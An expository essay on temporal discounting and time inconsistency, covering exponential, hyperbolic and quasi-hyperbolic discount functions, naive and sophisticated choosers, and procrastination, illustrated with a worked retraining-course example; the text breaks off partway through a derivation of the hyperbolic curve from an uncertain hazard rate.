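# Discounting your own future: whether preferences about a distant future self agree with present preferences

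## Present preferences about a future self

Temporal discounting is the tendency to give an outcome less weight the later it comes. Economists and psychologists study it through intertemporal choices, which are choices between costs and benefits that fall at different times, such as whether to save or spend, whether to retrain or stay in the same job, or whether to have a tooth out this week or next year. People usually discount to some degree, and they will often agree to undergo something unpleasant in five years that they would refuse to undergo today. A person's future self will also have a view of the plans the person makes now. Do the two views agree, and if not, is discounting the cause?

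### The two dates of a preference

Every preference about one's own life has two dates. The evaluation date is when the person holds the preference, and the outcome date is when the preferred thing happens. The delay is the time between them. If someone decides in March to start a diet in June, the evaluation date is in March, the outcome date is in June, and the delay is three months. In most decisions people have no reason to notice the two dates, because they consider the outcome from only one moment.

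The evaluation date and the diet's start date can change separately. If a person in March considers a diet that starts in September instead of June, the evaluation date stays the same and the delay grows. The delay shrinks if the diet stays in June and the person reconsiders it in April, in May and on the morning it should begin. A "future self" is the same person at a later evaluation date, and the phrase need not imply that there are two people.

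In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz distinguished between weighting a future pleasure by its calendar date and weighting it by its distance from the present. Suppose he gives special weight to drinking champagne next 26 September. If he does so because that day is his birthday, the weight will be the same in August as it was in January. If the weight depends on how far off the day is, it will change, and probably rise, as the day approaches. Strotz remarked that economists commonly overlooked this difference because it has no consequences in a theory that keeps the present date fixed. It matters a great deal once the present date moves, because weights that depend on distance can then bring a person into conflict with their own earlier plan, which weights that depend only on the calendar never do.

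Preferences can agree over time without being sensible. In *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), the philosopher Abelard Podgorski imagines a man called Garfield who minds pain on Mondays more than equal pain on any other day, and who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with it on a Monday. This attitude looks absurd, but it does not depend on how far away a Monday is or whether it has passed, so Garfield's preferences about each Monday of the year will be the same in January as in June.

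### Utility, weights and rates

In this literature, utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person when it happens. The size of the differences between these numbers matters, as well as their order. If we only rank outcomes, we can say that a year of hard study is worse than an ordinary year and that a year in a better job is better, but not whether the gain makes up for the loss. Fievet (2021) points out in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that choices over time compel a person to make this comparison between the sizes of changes in utility. The unit is still arbitrary, since doubling every number would not change any decision.

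The discount function gives the weight that a person puts on an outcome's utility at each delay from the evaluation date. By convention, the weight at no delay is 1. If the weight at one year is 0.9, then 20 units of utility a year from now count for 18 in today's decision. The discount rate is the proportional fall in the weight per unit of time. A fall from 1 to 0.9 over a year is a rate of 10 per cent, and so is a later fall from 0.50 to 0.45 over a year, although the weight drops by only half as much. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) instead define the rate as the negative of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each weight to the one before it, which is about 10.5 per cent in both cases. They give the proportional fall as an approximation. The rate can differ between delays.

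In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey (1928) explained why a discount rate for utility is not the same as an interest rate. Anyone who can borrow and lend freely at 5 per cent, however patient they are, must be equally pleased with £100 now and £105 in a year, since they can exchange one for the other. Their discount rate for money is therefore 5 per cent, but their discount rate for utility may be quite different, because an extra pound may benefit them more in one year than in another.

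Delay itself is only one of many reasons people care less about a later benefit. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for all of these reasons together and "time preference" only for a preference for immediate over delayed utility. Pure time preference means giving an outcome less weight only because it is later, with risk, wealth and taste held fixed. Podgorski compares dinner at a favourite restaurant tonight with a voucher for the same dinner in a year. By then the restaurant may have closed or the diner's tastes may have changed, and hardly anyone would call it irrational to prefer tonight's dinner for those reasons. Differences in wealth can also lead someone to prefer an earlier benefit without any pure time preference. A student who expects a good salary may want £100 now because it will buy more relief while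 they are poor. Frederick and colleagues note that the American economist Irving Fisher's diagrams of choice between two years allow for this, since one can read pure time preference off them at the points where the person consumes equal amounts in both years.

Not every concern with timing is a pure time preference. Some people want a life that gets better as it goes on, so they would rather have the good years late. Podgorski treats this as a preference about the shape of the whole life, which happens to require a certain order of events. His example of pure time preference is buying tickets for the first night of a film by his favourite director, although in a week the crowds would be thinner, the seats better and the film just as good.

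### The retraining example

Suppose that a person can take a year of retraining. It lowers their utility by 10 units in the first year, through lost pay and tiring evenings, and raises it by 12 units one year later, with no further effects. When asked today, they say they would start the course in five years but would not start it now.

The example is deliberately simple: the cost and benefit are certain, and they are 10 and 12 units whenever the course begins. In life, a person might have good reasons to give the same two answers. They may have a small child who will be at school in five years, or a debt that they will have paid off by then, so the course might cost them 15 units today and only 10 later. With the numbers fixed, only the delay differs. The benefit always comes a year after the cost, but the cost comes either immediately or in five years.

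Strotz found this attitude in the recruiting practice of the United States Army, which offered volunteers leave beginning on the day they enlisted. He thought the leave attracted men who wanted the security of army life but did not want it right away. They did not need the leave to put their affairs in order, he observed, since they could do that before enlisting.

Both answers about retraining have the same evaluation date, today, so the person has not changed their mind. They plan to start in five years, and they will depart from that plan only if they refuse when the five years are up. Their refusal to start today is some reason to expect that, but only if we assume they will feel the same way about starting immediately then as they do now.

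### Discounting, changing one's mind and changing one's values

Discounting describes how a person weighs earlier and later outcomes from a single date, so even heavy discounting does not by itself make them break a plan. Imagine someone so impatient that a benefit of 12 units never makes up for a cost of 10 units a year earlier. Offered a course with that cost and benefit, this person declines it whether it starts today or in five years, and still declines it when the five years have passed. This person may seem short-sighted, but their present and future selves agree completely.

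Changing one's mind when the time comes means judging the same outcomes, with the same fixed dates, differently at two times. For example, in 2030 a person plans to retrain in 2035, and in 2035 they refuse. Economists call this time inconsistency, but the standard sense of the term is limited to cases where nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz stipulated that the person's original expectations, both of their desires and of their means, have turned out to be right. They have learned nothing new, and the course is exactly as tiring and as useful as they had supposed. Only the starting point of the discount function has changed. It is always the present, so the cost that was five years away is now immediate. Strotz likened this to becoming "a different person", one whose weights are the earlier ones counted from a later starting point. The shift raises the weight of both the cost and the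 benefit, so it can reverse the decision only if it raises one proportionally more than the other.

A plan may also contain conditions. Cohen and colleagues define consistency in terms of preferences that depend on how things turn out, so many apparent changes of mind count as consistent. If someone planned in 2030 to retrain unless their industry collapsed, and it collapses in 2034, they are still following the plan when they stay at home in 2035.

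A change in values alters the utilities themselves, not just their weights. By 2035 the person may have stopped caring about the career that the course would open, so a benefit they once valued at 12 units is now worth 6 to them. Their refusal to take the course looks just like time inconsistency to an onlooker, but it calls for a different response. A deposit that they would lose by withdrawing might help someone who still values the career but balks at the first year, but it would push someone whose values have changed into a course they no longer want.

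Strotz's formula allows for some changes of taste. Utility can depend on the calendar date, so a person who expects to enjoy quiet evenings more at sixty than at thirty can plan for that at thirty, and the two selves need not disagree. Strotz acknowledged that consistent planning becomes more complicated when the utility of the same outcome on the same date depends on when the person evaluates it, and his main result does not cover that case.

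### From Rae to Strotz

The study of these choices began with the motives for impatience. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae asked why some nations grew richer than others. As Frederick and colleagues recount, he thought that concern for one's heirs and habits of self-restraint led people to save, while the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasure led them to spend. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889), based his theory of interest on the claim that present goods are generally worth more than future goods of the same kind and number, and he attributed part of the difference to people's incomplete picture of their future wants. Fisher, in *The Theory of Interest* (1930), traced impatience to the size, timing and certainty of a person's income and to personal traits such as short-sightedness, a weak will and the habit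 of spending freely. Ramsey had already objected in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came merely from weakness of the imagination. He was discussing how much a nation should save, and he may not have meant to condemn the practice in private life. In a 1925 talk, which Dasgupta (2023) quotes in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Ramsey had applied perspective to time as well as to space, so that the distant cooling of the world had almost no present value for him. In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson reduced all the earlier motives to one number, a constant discount rate. Fievet shows that his main purpose was to find a way to measure utility, and Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind. In 1955 Strotz asked whether people who are free to reconsider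 a plan will keep to it, even if everything turns out as they expected. He answered that they generally will not unless they discount at a constant rate.

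## The standard model of discounting at a constant rate

The model that Strotz was examining comes from Samuelson's paper of 1937, and economists now call it discounted utility. A person adds up the utility of every year in a plan, with less weight on the later years, and picks the plan with the largest total. If c₀ stands for what happens to the person this year, c₁ for what happens next year and so on, the value of a plan today is

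U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + … = Σ δᵗu(cₜ)

The letter c stands for consumption, which can include anything that matters to the person in that year, including tiring evenings. The function u turns the year's events into utility. The discount factor δ (delta) is the weight on utility one year away. If δ is 0.97, each further year of delay reduces the remaining weight by 3 per cent, so the discount rate is 3 per cent. Many economists instead write δ as 1/(1 + ρ) and call ρ the discount rate, which would be about 3.1 per cent here.

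In *The Development of a Theory of Rational Intertemporal Choice*, Loewe (2006) traces the formula to compound interest. At 5 per cent, £100 grows to £105 after one year and £110.25 after two. To find today's value of £110.25 due in two years, one therefore divides it by 1.05 twice. Samuelson applied the same repeated division to utility.

### What the formula leaves out

Frederick and colleagues review the assumptions economists make when they use this formula. One is that people should judge a new option by how it affects their whole plan, not on its own. Someone who can give up $5,000 now for $10,000 in five years should compare the best life they could arrange with the offer to the best without it. A person with savings might spread the loss over several years and hardly feel it. Frederick and colleagues consider this sensible advice but doubt that people can follow it, since few have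 a plan for every future year that they could recalculate.

The model also adds up utilities across dates, so their pattern matters only through discounting. Without discounting, four years at 5, 5, 5 and 5 units are exactly as good as four years at 2, 8, 2 and 8. The formula cannot represent a preference for a steady life or for one that improves over time.

The model also assumes that consumption at one date does not affect how much a person enjoys something at another. Whether someone prefers Italian or Thai food tonight should not depend on what they ate yesterday. Samuelson himself conceded in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday, and the wine he would drink tomorrow, could affect his choice between wine and milk today. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014) point out in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* that the assumption excludes habits. In the retraining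 example, the first year can lead to a better job in the second, but the difficulty of the training cannot make the person enjoy that job more.

Economists also usually assume that tastes are fixed, so the same events bring the same utility in any year. Frederick and colleagues note that most economists would admit that tastes change, but keep the assumption for convenience. Finally, the model applies one discount rate to everything. If people discounted bananas and vacations at different rates, a person would have no single time preference, only a "banana time preference" and a "vacation time preference".

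Samuelson did not offer the model to describe how people choose or how they should choose. Fievet quotes him as assuming a constant rate "for simplicity" and warning of "serious limitations" at the end of his paper. Samuelson also disavowed any connection between utility, as he used the term, and welfare. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's success largely to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound interest formula, rather than to research showing that it was true.

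### From a constant rate to an exponential curve

The constant rate follows from a condition called stationarity. Under this condition, a person's ranking of two dated outcomes at a single evaluation date stays the same when both are delayed by the same amount. Someone who is indifferent between €1,000 today and €1,100 in a year must also be indifferent between €1,000 in five years and €1,100 in six.

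Let D(t) be the weight on utility at a delay of t years, with D(0) = 1, and suppose that a person is indifferent between a units of utility now and b units after t years. Then a = bD(t). Now postpone both by s years. The person must still be indifferent, so aD(s) = bD(s + t). Replacing a with bD(t) and dividing by b gives

D(s + t) = D(s)D(t)

The weight at seven years, for example, must be the weight at five years multiplied by the weight at two. If s and t are both 1, then D(2) = D(1)², and repeating the step gives D(n) = D(1)ⁿ for any whole number of years n. Fractions of a year follow the same rule. Two half-years make a year, so D(½) must be the square root of D(1). If the weight changes without jumps, these values determine the weight at every delay in between. If we write δ for D(1), the only solution is D(t) = δᵗ, and δ lies between 0 and 1 if the weight falls with delay. This curve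 is called exponential, and it falls by the same proportion every year.

A weight that falls in a straight line does not meet the condition, because each year's drop is a larger proportion of what remains. Suppose that the weight starts at 1 and drops by 0.03 a year. The line and the exponential curve barely differ at first, when the weight falls by about 3 per cent a year. But after 30 years the weight on the line is 0.10, and a year later it is 0.07, a fall of 30 per cent. A person who discounted in this way would be willing to wait a year now for a small improvement, but would refuse to wait a year for the same improvement three decades away.

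### The retraining year at 3 per cent

The retraining course costs 10 units in its first year and brings 12 units a year later. With δ = 0.97, its value if it starts now is

−10 + 0.97 × 12 = +1.64

If the course starts in five years, the cost has a weight of 0.97⁵, or about 0.859, and the benefit a weight of 0.97⁶, or about 0.833. The value is then about −8.59 + 10.00 = +1.41, so the person accepts the course at either date. Postponing the course by n years multiplies both the cost and the benefit by δⁿ, so the total shrinks but cannot change sign. When the five years have passed, the value is +1.64 again and the person starts the course as planned.

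Someone more impatient might refuse the course. The break-even value of δ is 10/12, a discount rate of about 16.7 per cent. At 20 per cent, the course is worth −0.40 if it starts now and −0.13 if it starts in five years. No constant rate would lead someone to refuse the course if it starts now but accept it if it starts in five years. A person who gives those two answers is not discounting as the model describes, provided the cost and benefit are 10 and 12 units at both dates.

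A person's preferences can reverse over time even when each kind of outcome is discounted at a constant rate, if the rates differ. Suppose the person discounts the cost of the course at 1 per cent a year and the benefit at 3 per cent. The course is still worth +1.64 if it starts now, but if it starts in ten years, the cost counts for 9.04 and the benefit for only 8.58. The person would turn down the later course and then, when the ten years were up, want to take it.

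### How much a distant self counts

A small change in the discount rate has little effect over five years but a large effect over fifty. The table shows the weight given to one unit of utility at three delays.

| Annual discount rate | 5 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.951 | 0.740 | 0.605 |
| 3 per cent | 0.859 | 0.401 | 0.218 |
| 10 per cent | 0.590 | 0.042 | 0.005 |

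At 1 per cent, the weight halves about every 69 years, so a person gives their old age more than half the weight of the present. At 3 per cent, it halves about every 23 years. At 10 per cent, it halves in under seven years, and a 25-year-old would give up one unit now only to gain about 194 units at age 75.

A person who discounts the future heavily but at a constant rate still keeps to their plans. If at 25 they give the year when they are 75 nine-tenths of the weight of the year when they are 74, they will do the same at 74. They may reach old age poor and wish they had saved more, but in the model they never reverse an earlier decision about the years still to come.

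### The conditions behind the formula

Samuelson started from the formula, and later economists proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if they were using it.

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) considered consumption programmes that go on for ever. He assumed that preferences are continuous (they have no sudden jumps), sensitive (a change in consumption can make a programme better or worse) and stationary. He proved that these assumptions imply impatience, a preference for having better things sooner, at least for broad classes of programmes. If trade-offs between some periods also do not depend on consumption in the others, the discounted utility formula follows. Koopmans admitted that he could not claim "a high degree of realism" for that independence, since goods might complement each other across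 periods.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, reduce Koopmans' argument to two main conditions. A trade-off between today and tomorrow must not depend on what comes afterwards. And if two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else one period earlier must not change which programme is better. They also found that Koopmans, by requiring a ranking of every possible programme, had unintentionally ruled out any utility function without an upper limit. Their corrected theorem covers only programmes whose total discounted utility is finite, and they add the condition that consumption in the sufficiently remote future makes little difference to a choice.

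Koopmans's result does not show that a person must discount, because it depends largely on the future being endless. If every year had the same weight, one unit a year for ever and two units a year for ever would both add up to infinity, and the sum could not rank them. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* reports a more general result by Koopmans and two colleagues: no utility function over all such consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also meet his other conditions. But a human life ends, and over a finite number of years a plain sum with δ = 1 works well. Frederick and colleagues make a similar objection to the argument that people without impatience would put off all consumption for ever, because it assumes infinitely long lives.

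In 1982 Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein considered choices between single outcomes, each at a single date, such as £100 now or £110 in a year, without assuming an endless future. *Choice Over Time* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) lists Fishburn and Rubinstein's five conditions, given here for gains only. The person can rank all the dated outcomes without cycles, prefers more to less, prefers sooner to later, and has preferences that are continuous and stationary. Fishburn and Rubinstein proved that such a person ranks outcomes by δᵗu(x), where x is the outcome and t its delay.

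Their theorem allows any δ between 0 and 1, provided that one adjusts the utility function to match, which Manzini and Mariotti think economists often neglect. Suppose a person ranks dated gains with δ = 0.97. If we square all the utilities and also square δ, which makes it about 0.941, every comparison between two single gains stays the same. The person's choices are therefore equally compatible with a discount rate of 3 per cent and one of 5.9 per cent.

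For the same reason, the person with the higher δ is not necessarily more willing to wait. Someone whose utility is proportional to the amount of money, and whose δ is 0.93, would accept £107.53 in a year instead of £100 now. Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount, and whose δ is 0.95, would need £110.80.

Plans that bring utility at several dates remove this freedom. With δ = 0.97, a person prefers 10 units this year and 10 next year, worth 19.7, to nothing this year and 20 next year, worth 19.4. Squaring both the utilities and δ reverses the preference, making the first plan worth 194 and the second 376. Choices among such plans can therefore distinguish the two descriptions, and in the theorem of Bleichrodt and colleagues they determine δ uniquely. The retraining example, with a cost followed by a benefit, is such a plan.

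Fishburn and Rubinstein knew of "no persuasive argument for stationarity as a psychologically viable assumption", and they proved a second theorem that replaces it with a weaker condition. Under that condition, a person's choices still fit a utility function multiplied by a weight that falls with delay, but the weight need not fall at a constant rate. Manzini and Mariotti doubt that the weaker condition is much more plausible than stationarity.

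### Which plans survive a second look

Koopmans, Fishburn and Rubinstein all kept the evaluation date fixed, and stationarity is a separate property from keeping to a plan as time passes. Strotz moved the date, imagining a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume over several years. In the best plan, the last bit consumed in each year adds the same weighted utility, because otherwise the person could gain by moving a little consumption from one year to another. How the person divides goods between two future years therefore depends on the ratio of their weights.

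Suppose that in 1956 a person decides how much to consume in 1957 and how much in 1958. When they reconsider in 1957, the delays have shrunk from one and two years to zero and one. They will keep to the plan if 1958 has the same weight relative to 1957 as before, and will otherwise want to shift consumption from one year to the other. For them to keep to their plans at every date, the weight must fall by the same proportion with each year of delay. Strotz called this "the harmony case". Samuelson had already noticed, as Fievet shows, that a person with a constant discount rate would make the same decisions if they discounted afresh from each new moment. Strotz proved that, among discount functions that depend only on delay, only those with a constant rate have this property. The rate can be zero (δ = 1), so a person who does not discount at all is also consistent.

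According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, many economists took this as a reason to treat exponential discounting as the rational way to discount, although Samuelson had made no such claim. Whether those economists were right depends on arguments about rationality that the algebra cannot settle.

The result also requires the person to use the same discount function at every evaluation date, as Frederick and colleagues point out. Someone might discount at a constant 3 per cent today and at a constant 20 per cent five years from now. They would plan today to retrain in five years, but refuse when the time came, even though their discounting was exponential on both occasions.

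The other condition is that the weight depends on delay alone. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, gives an example where it also depends on age. The weight is the person's current age divided by their age when the outcome happens. At 20, the person gives age 40 a weight of one half and age 60 a weight of one third, so 40 counts one and a half times as much as 60. At 40, the weights are 1 and two thirds, and the ratio is the same. Because the ratio does not change, the person never revises a plan, even though their discount rate falls as the outcome gets further away. Constant discounting is therefore sufficient for consistency if the rate does not change as the person ages, but it is necessary only for people whose weights depend on delay alone.

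### What an observed discount rate contains

Choices about money show how much less a person values a later pound, but pure time preference is only one reason for the difference. The English economist William Stanley Jevons separated some of the others in 1871. According to Loewe, Jevons held that people should spread a good over several days so that its marginal utility (the utility of the last unit consumed), multiplied by the chance that the good will still be usable, is the same each day. Loewe gives the example of three bottles of wine and three of milkshake. The wine will keep, so it is better to drink one bottle a day than all three at once, when the third would bring little pleasure. The milkshake may spoil, which is a reason to drink more of it on the first day. Jevons then added a further fraction because future pleasures influence people less than present ones. He thought it rational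 to allow for uncertainty, but considered discounting by the further fraction a failure of foresight.

We can divide the chance of losing the benefit into the risk of dying first and all other risks. Suppose that someone compares an extra pound now with a promised pound in a year, and take the following invented figures:

- They have a 1 per cent chance of dying within the year, so the weight is 0.99.
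- There is a 1 per cent chance that the payer will default, which gives another 0.99.
- They expect to spend 2 per cent more next year, and the utility of an extra pound falls in proportion as spending rises. This gives 1/1.02, or about 0.98.
- Their pure time preference is 1 per cent a year, which gives a final 0.99.

These multiply to about 0.951, so the person discounts the promised pound by 4.9 per cent and would need about £105 in a year to give up £100 now. Only about a fifth of that discount is pure time preference. The 3 per cent in the retraining example is all pure time preference, because the cost and benefit there are certain and already in units of utility.

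The wealth component can also work in the opposite direction. If the same person is about to retire and expects to spend 5 per cent less next year, an extra pound will be worth more to them then. The combined weight rises to about 1.02, so they would rather have the pound later, even though they still care slightly less about later utility itself. An observer who saw only the choice might conclude that they had no pure time preference.

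Samuelson suggested a way to remove the effect of wealth. An experimenter gives a person a sum to spend over several years and varies the interest rate on the unspent part until the person chooses to spend the same amount every year. An extra pound then brings the same utility in each year, so the interest rate equals the discount rate. At a higher interest rate, spending rises from year to year, and at a lower one it falls. The method depends on the model's other assumptions, including constant prices and tastes. Samuelson also left out risk, so in an actual experiment the rate would still include the person's chance of dying.

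The risk of death does not act like a constant discount rate. Drouhin notes that it typically rises with age, and at an increasing pace, so it removes a larger proportion of the weight with each later year of life. But it need not make anyone abandon a plan. Suppose that of every 100 people aged 40, 96 reach 50, 90 reach 60 and 75 reach 70. Based on survival alone, a person of 40 gives age 60 a weight of 0.90 and age 70 a weight of 0.75. A person who has reached 50 gives them weights of about 0.94 and 0.78. Both weights have risen, but age 60 still counts for 1.2 times as much as age 70.

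## How falling discount rates produce reversals

The retraining course is worth taking only if the discount rate over the year between its cost and its benefit is below about 16.7 per cent. Someone who would start in five years but not today must therefore have a higher rate than that between now and next year, and a lower one between five and six years from now. Psychologists and economists usually describe such people with one of two discount functions, both of which have higher rates at short delays than at long ones.

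### Two curves

The hyperbolic discount function gives utility at a delay of t years a weight of

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the constant k determines how quickly the weight falls. If k is 0.25, the weight drops from 1 to 0.8 in the first year, a fall of 20 per cent. Between the fifth year and the sixth it drops from 0.444 to 0.400, a fall of only 10 per cent.

The hyperbolic curve came out of research on animals. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces it to the psychologists Shin-Ho Chung and Richard Herrnstein and to the "matching law", which states that an animal divides its responses between two options in proportion to the reward each one yields. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* explains that a constant discount rate can account for choosing a small early reward over a larger later one, but not for the switch to the larger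 reward that often occurs when experimenters add the same delay to both. An exponential curve can produce that switch only with a separate rate for each reward. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that the hyperbolic curve also explains people's impulsive choices.

The quasi-hyperbolic discount function has a simpler pattern. The weights on this year and the following years are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

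δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β (beta) is an extra reduction that applies equally to everything after the present. If β is 1, the person discounts at a constant rate. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced these weights in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968) to describe how a generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), David Laibson applied them to the later periods of a single life. Rasmusen notes that multiplying the weight on the present by 1/β, instead of multiplying all the others by β, would describe the same preferences. If β is 0.7, for example, the present counts about 1.43 times as much as it would under a constant rate.

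The table compares the two functions, with k = 0.25 in the first and β = 0.7 and δ = 0.97 in the second.

| Delay | Hyperbolic weight | Fall over the next year | Quasi-hyperbolic weight | Fall over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20.0 per cent | 1 | 32.1 per cent |
| 1 year | 0.800 | 16.7 per cent | 0.679 | 3.0 per cent |
| 5 years | 0.444 | 10.0 per cent | 0.601 | 3.0 per cent |
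| 30 years | 0.118 | 2.9 per cent | 0.281 | 3.0 per cent |
| 50 years | 0.074 | 1.8 per cent | 0.153 | 3.0 per cent |

Neither person is simply impatient. The hyperbolic person starts out discounting at 20 per cent a year but gives an outcome fifty years away a weight of 0.074. If the rate stayed at 20 per cent, that weight would be about 0.00001.

### The retraining course under each curve

For the hyperbolic person, the course is worth

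−10 + 12/1.25 = −0.40

if it starts now, and

−10/2.25 + 12/2.5 = +0.36

if it starts in five years. At a delay of one year the cost and the benefit both count for 8 units, so the value is exactly zero. The person accepts any course that starts more than a year away and refuses any that starts sooner. If they apply the same curve afresh from each new present, a plan to start in five years will survive for four years and then collapse.

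For the quasi-hyperbolic person, a course that starts now is worth

−10 + 0.7 × 0.97 × 12 = −1.85

If it starts in five years, its value is 0.7 times the +1.41 that a person with a constant rate of 3 per cent would give it, or +0.99. If it starts next year, the value is +1.11. When both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, β cannot change the sign of the value, because it reduces both by the same proportion. It can change the sign only when the cost is immediate and the benefit is not.

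The two models therefore predict that the plan fails at different times. Suppose the college asks students to confirm their places six months before the course begins. The hyperbolic person then values the course at −0.16 and gives up the place, although no part of the course is immediate yet. The quasi-hyperbolic person confirms, and backs out only when the first year arrives. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki observe that quasi-hyperbolic preferences satisfy stationarity from the first future period onwards, so they can reverse only when one of the outcomes reaches the present.

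This result depends on how long the present lasts, which *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) lists among the open questions about discounting. The calculation above treats the whole first year of training as immediate. If the present were a single day, and the cost and the benefit were each spread evenly over their years, nearly all of the cost would lie in the future too. The course would be worth about +1.1 today, and the person would enrol. Any temptation to skip class would come later, on evenings when they had to choose between going and staying at home.

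In a 2010 lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson asked his audience to choose between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute one in an hour, and then between the same massages a week later. Someone who takes the shorter massage today but the longer one next week already treats an hour from now as the future. If the value of a massage is proportional to its length, a hyperbolic curve can produce those choices only when k exceeds one third per hour. At that k, an outcome a year away would have a weight of about one three-thousandth, so one value of k can hardly explain both the massage choices and the retraining course.

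### Naive and sophisticated choosers

A person who will later want to change a plan may or may not foresee this. A naive chooser believes that their later self will share their present preferences, while a sophisticated chooser predicts the later self's preferences correctly and plans around them. Strotz and Pollak described both possibilities, and O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), worked out how the two types behave differently.

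In their main example, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, and missing them lowers the person's utility by 3, 5, 8 and 13 units respectively. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it. Present-biased people have a β of one half, and δ is 1 for everyone. Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film.

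The naive person compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week, which counts for only 2.5, and goes to the cinema. The next Saturday they compare 5 with half of 8, or 4, and go again. On the third they compare 8 with half of 13, or 6.5, and go once more. Each time they intend to delay the report by only a week, but on the last Saturday they have to write it and miss the best film.

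The sophisticated person reasons backwards. On the third Saturday they would put the report off, as the naive person does, so waiting on the second Saturday would mean missing the film worth 13. Half of 13 is more than 5, so they will write the report on the second Saturday. Knowing this, they see the first film, because missing a film worth 5 next week counts for less than missing one worth 3 today. They delay by one week instead of the naive person's three.

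Foresight can leave a person worse off, because expecting to give in later gives them less reason to resist now. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this by changing the example so that the person has a coupon for one of the four films, which makes the reward immediate. The naive person expects to hold out for the best film but gives in on the third Saturday and sees the one worth 8. The sophisticated person knows they would give in on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, waiting a week for that film would count for only 4, so they would take the film worth 5. On the first Saturday, that 5 counts for only 2.5, so they use the coupon on the worst film.

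### Always planning to start next year

The report has a deadline, but people can put off many worthwhile things indefinitely. Suppose the retraining course is open every year and the naive person, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.97, first considers it in 2030.

1. Starting in 2030 is worth −1.85, starting in 2031 is worth +1.11 and starting in 2032 is worth +1.08. Never starting is worth 0. The best plan is to start in 2031.
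2. The person expects to keep to this plan. They assume that in 2031 they will discount at a constant 3 per cent, and at that rate an immediate start is worth +1.64.
3. When 2031 comes, the first year of the course is immediate. Starting at once is worth −1.85, and starting in 2032 is worth +1.11.
4. The person now plans to start in 2032. The same comparison recurs every year, so they always intend to retrain and never do.

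A sophisticated person with the same preferences does not retrain either. They know that their 2031 self will refuse to start, and they would rather never start than start in 2030. But they would gladly accept an arrangement today that bound them to start in 2031.

In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin use "procrastination" more narrowly, to mean never doing a task that the person would rather do now than never do. The retraining course is not such a task, because starting it now is worth −1.85 and never starting it is worth 0. It would become one if the better job brought, say, 2 units every year from the year after the course. Their model treats such benefits as lasting for ever, which makes starting now worth +35.3, starting in one year +37.1, in two years +36.0 and in three years +34.9. The person would rather wait a year or two than start now, but would rather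 start now than wait three years.

The sophisticated person therefore starts within two years. Any of the three years is possible in the model, depending on what they expect their later selves to do. The naive person expects to start next year, prefers that to starting now, and so never gets the better job.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also consider people who know they are present-biased but underestimate how much. Even a small underestimate can make them put off starting forever. Suppose a person's β is 0.7 but they believe it will be 0.8 from next year. They predict that their later self will accept a delay of one year but not two, so they expect to start within two years even if they do not start now. They can tolerate that delay, so they wait, and next year they make the same prediction and wait again. In this example, anyone who expects a β above about 0.76 never starts.

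Adding a better option can make the outcome worse. Suppose a short course costs 2 units and brings 1.2 units a year. Taking it now is worth 25.2 and taking it next year is worth 25.0, so even the naive person takes it immediately if it is the only option. If the college also offers the longer course, the naive person plans to take that one next year, because doing so is worth 37.1, and ends up taking neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that in practice deadlines end many delays and that people may eventually notice they never carry out their plans, but doubt that such learning is quick or carries over from one situation to another.

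### An unknown risk that gives the same curve

These reversals occur because the person applies the same falling discount rates from each new present. A rate that falls with delay does not always have this effect. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that a person with no pure time preference could have a hyperbolic discount function because of a risk of unknown size.

Suppose an outcome may be lost before it arrives. The hazard rate is the chance of losing it per unit of time, given that it has not already been lost. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, the chance that the outcome survives for t years is e^(−λt), which falls exponentially. Said explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) that this chance can serve as the discount function.

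People rarely know the hazard rate. If half of all promises never fail and the other half have a 50 per cent chance of failing each year, a promise of unknown type has a 75 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 62.5 per cent chance of lasting two. The risk of failure is therefore 25 per cent in the first year but only about 17 per cent in the second for a promise that survives the first. Unsafe promises tend to fail early, so those that remain are safer on average.

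Sozou allowed for every possible hazard rate. Let the person's prior, meaning their beliefs before they have observed anything, be an exponential distribution with mean k. Its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so low hazards are more likely than high ones. The weight on an outcome t years away is its chance of surviving, averaged over all the hazards:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

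The last integral equals 1/(1/k + t). Multiplying it by 1/k gives

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

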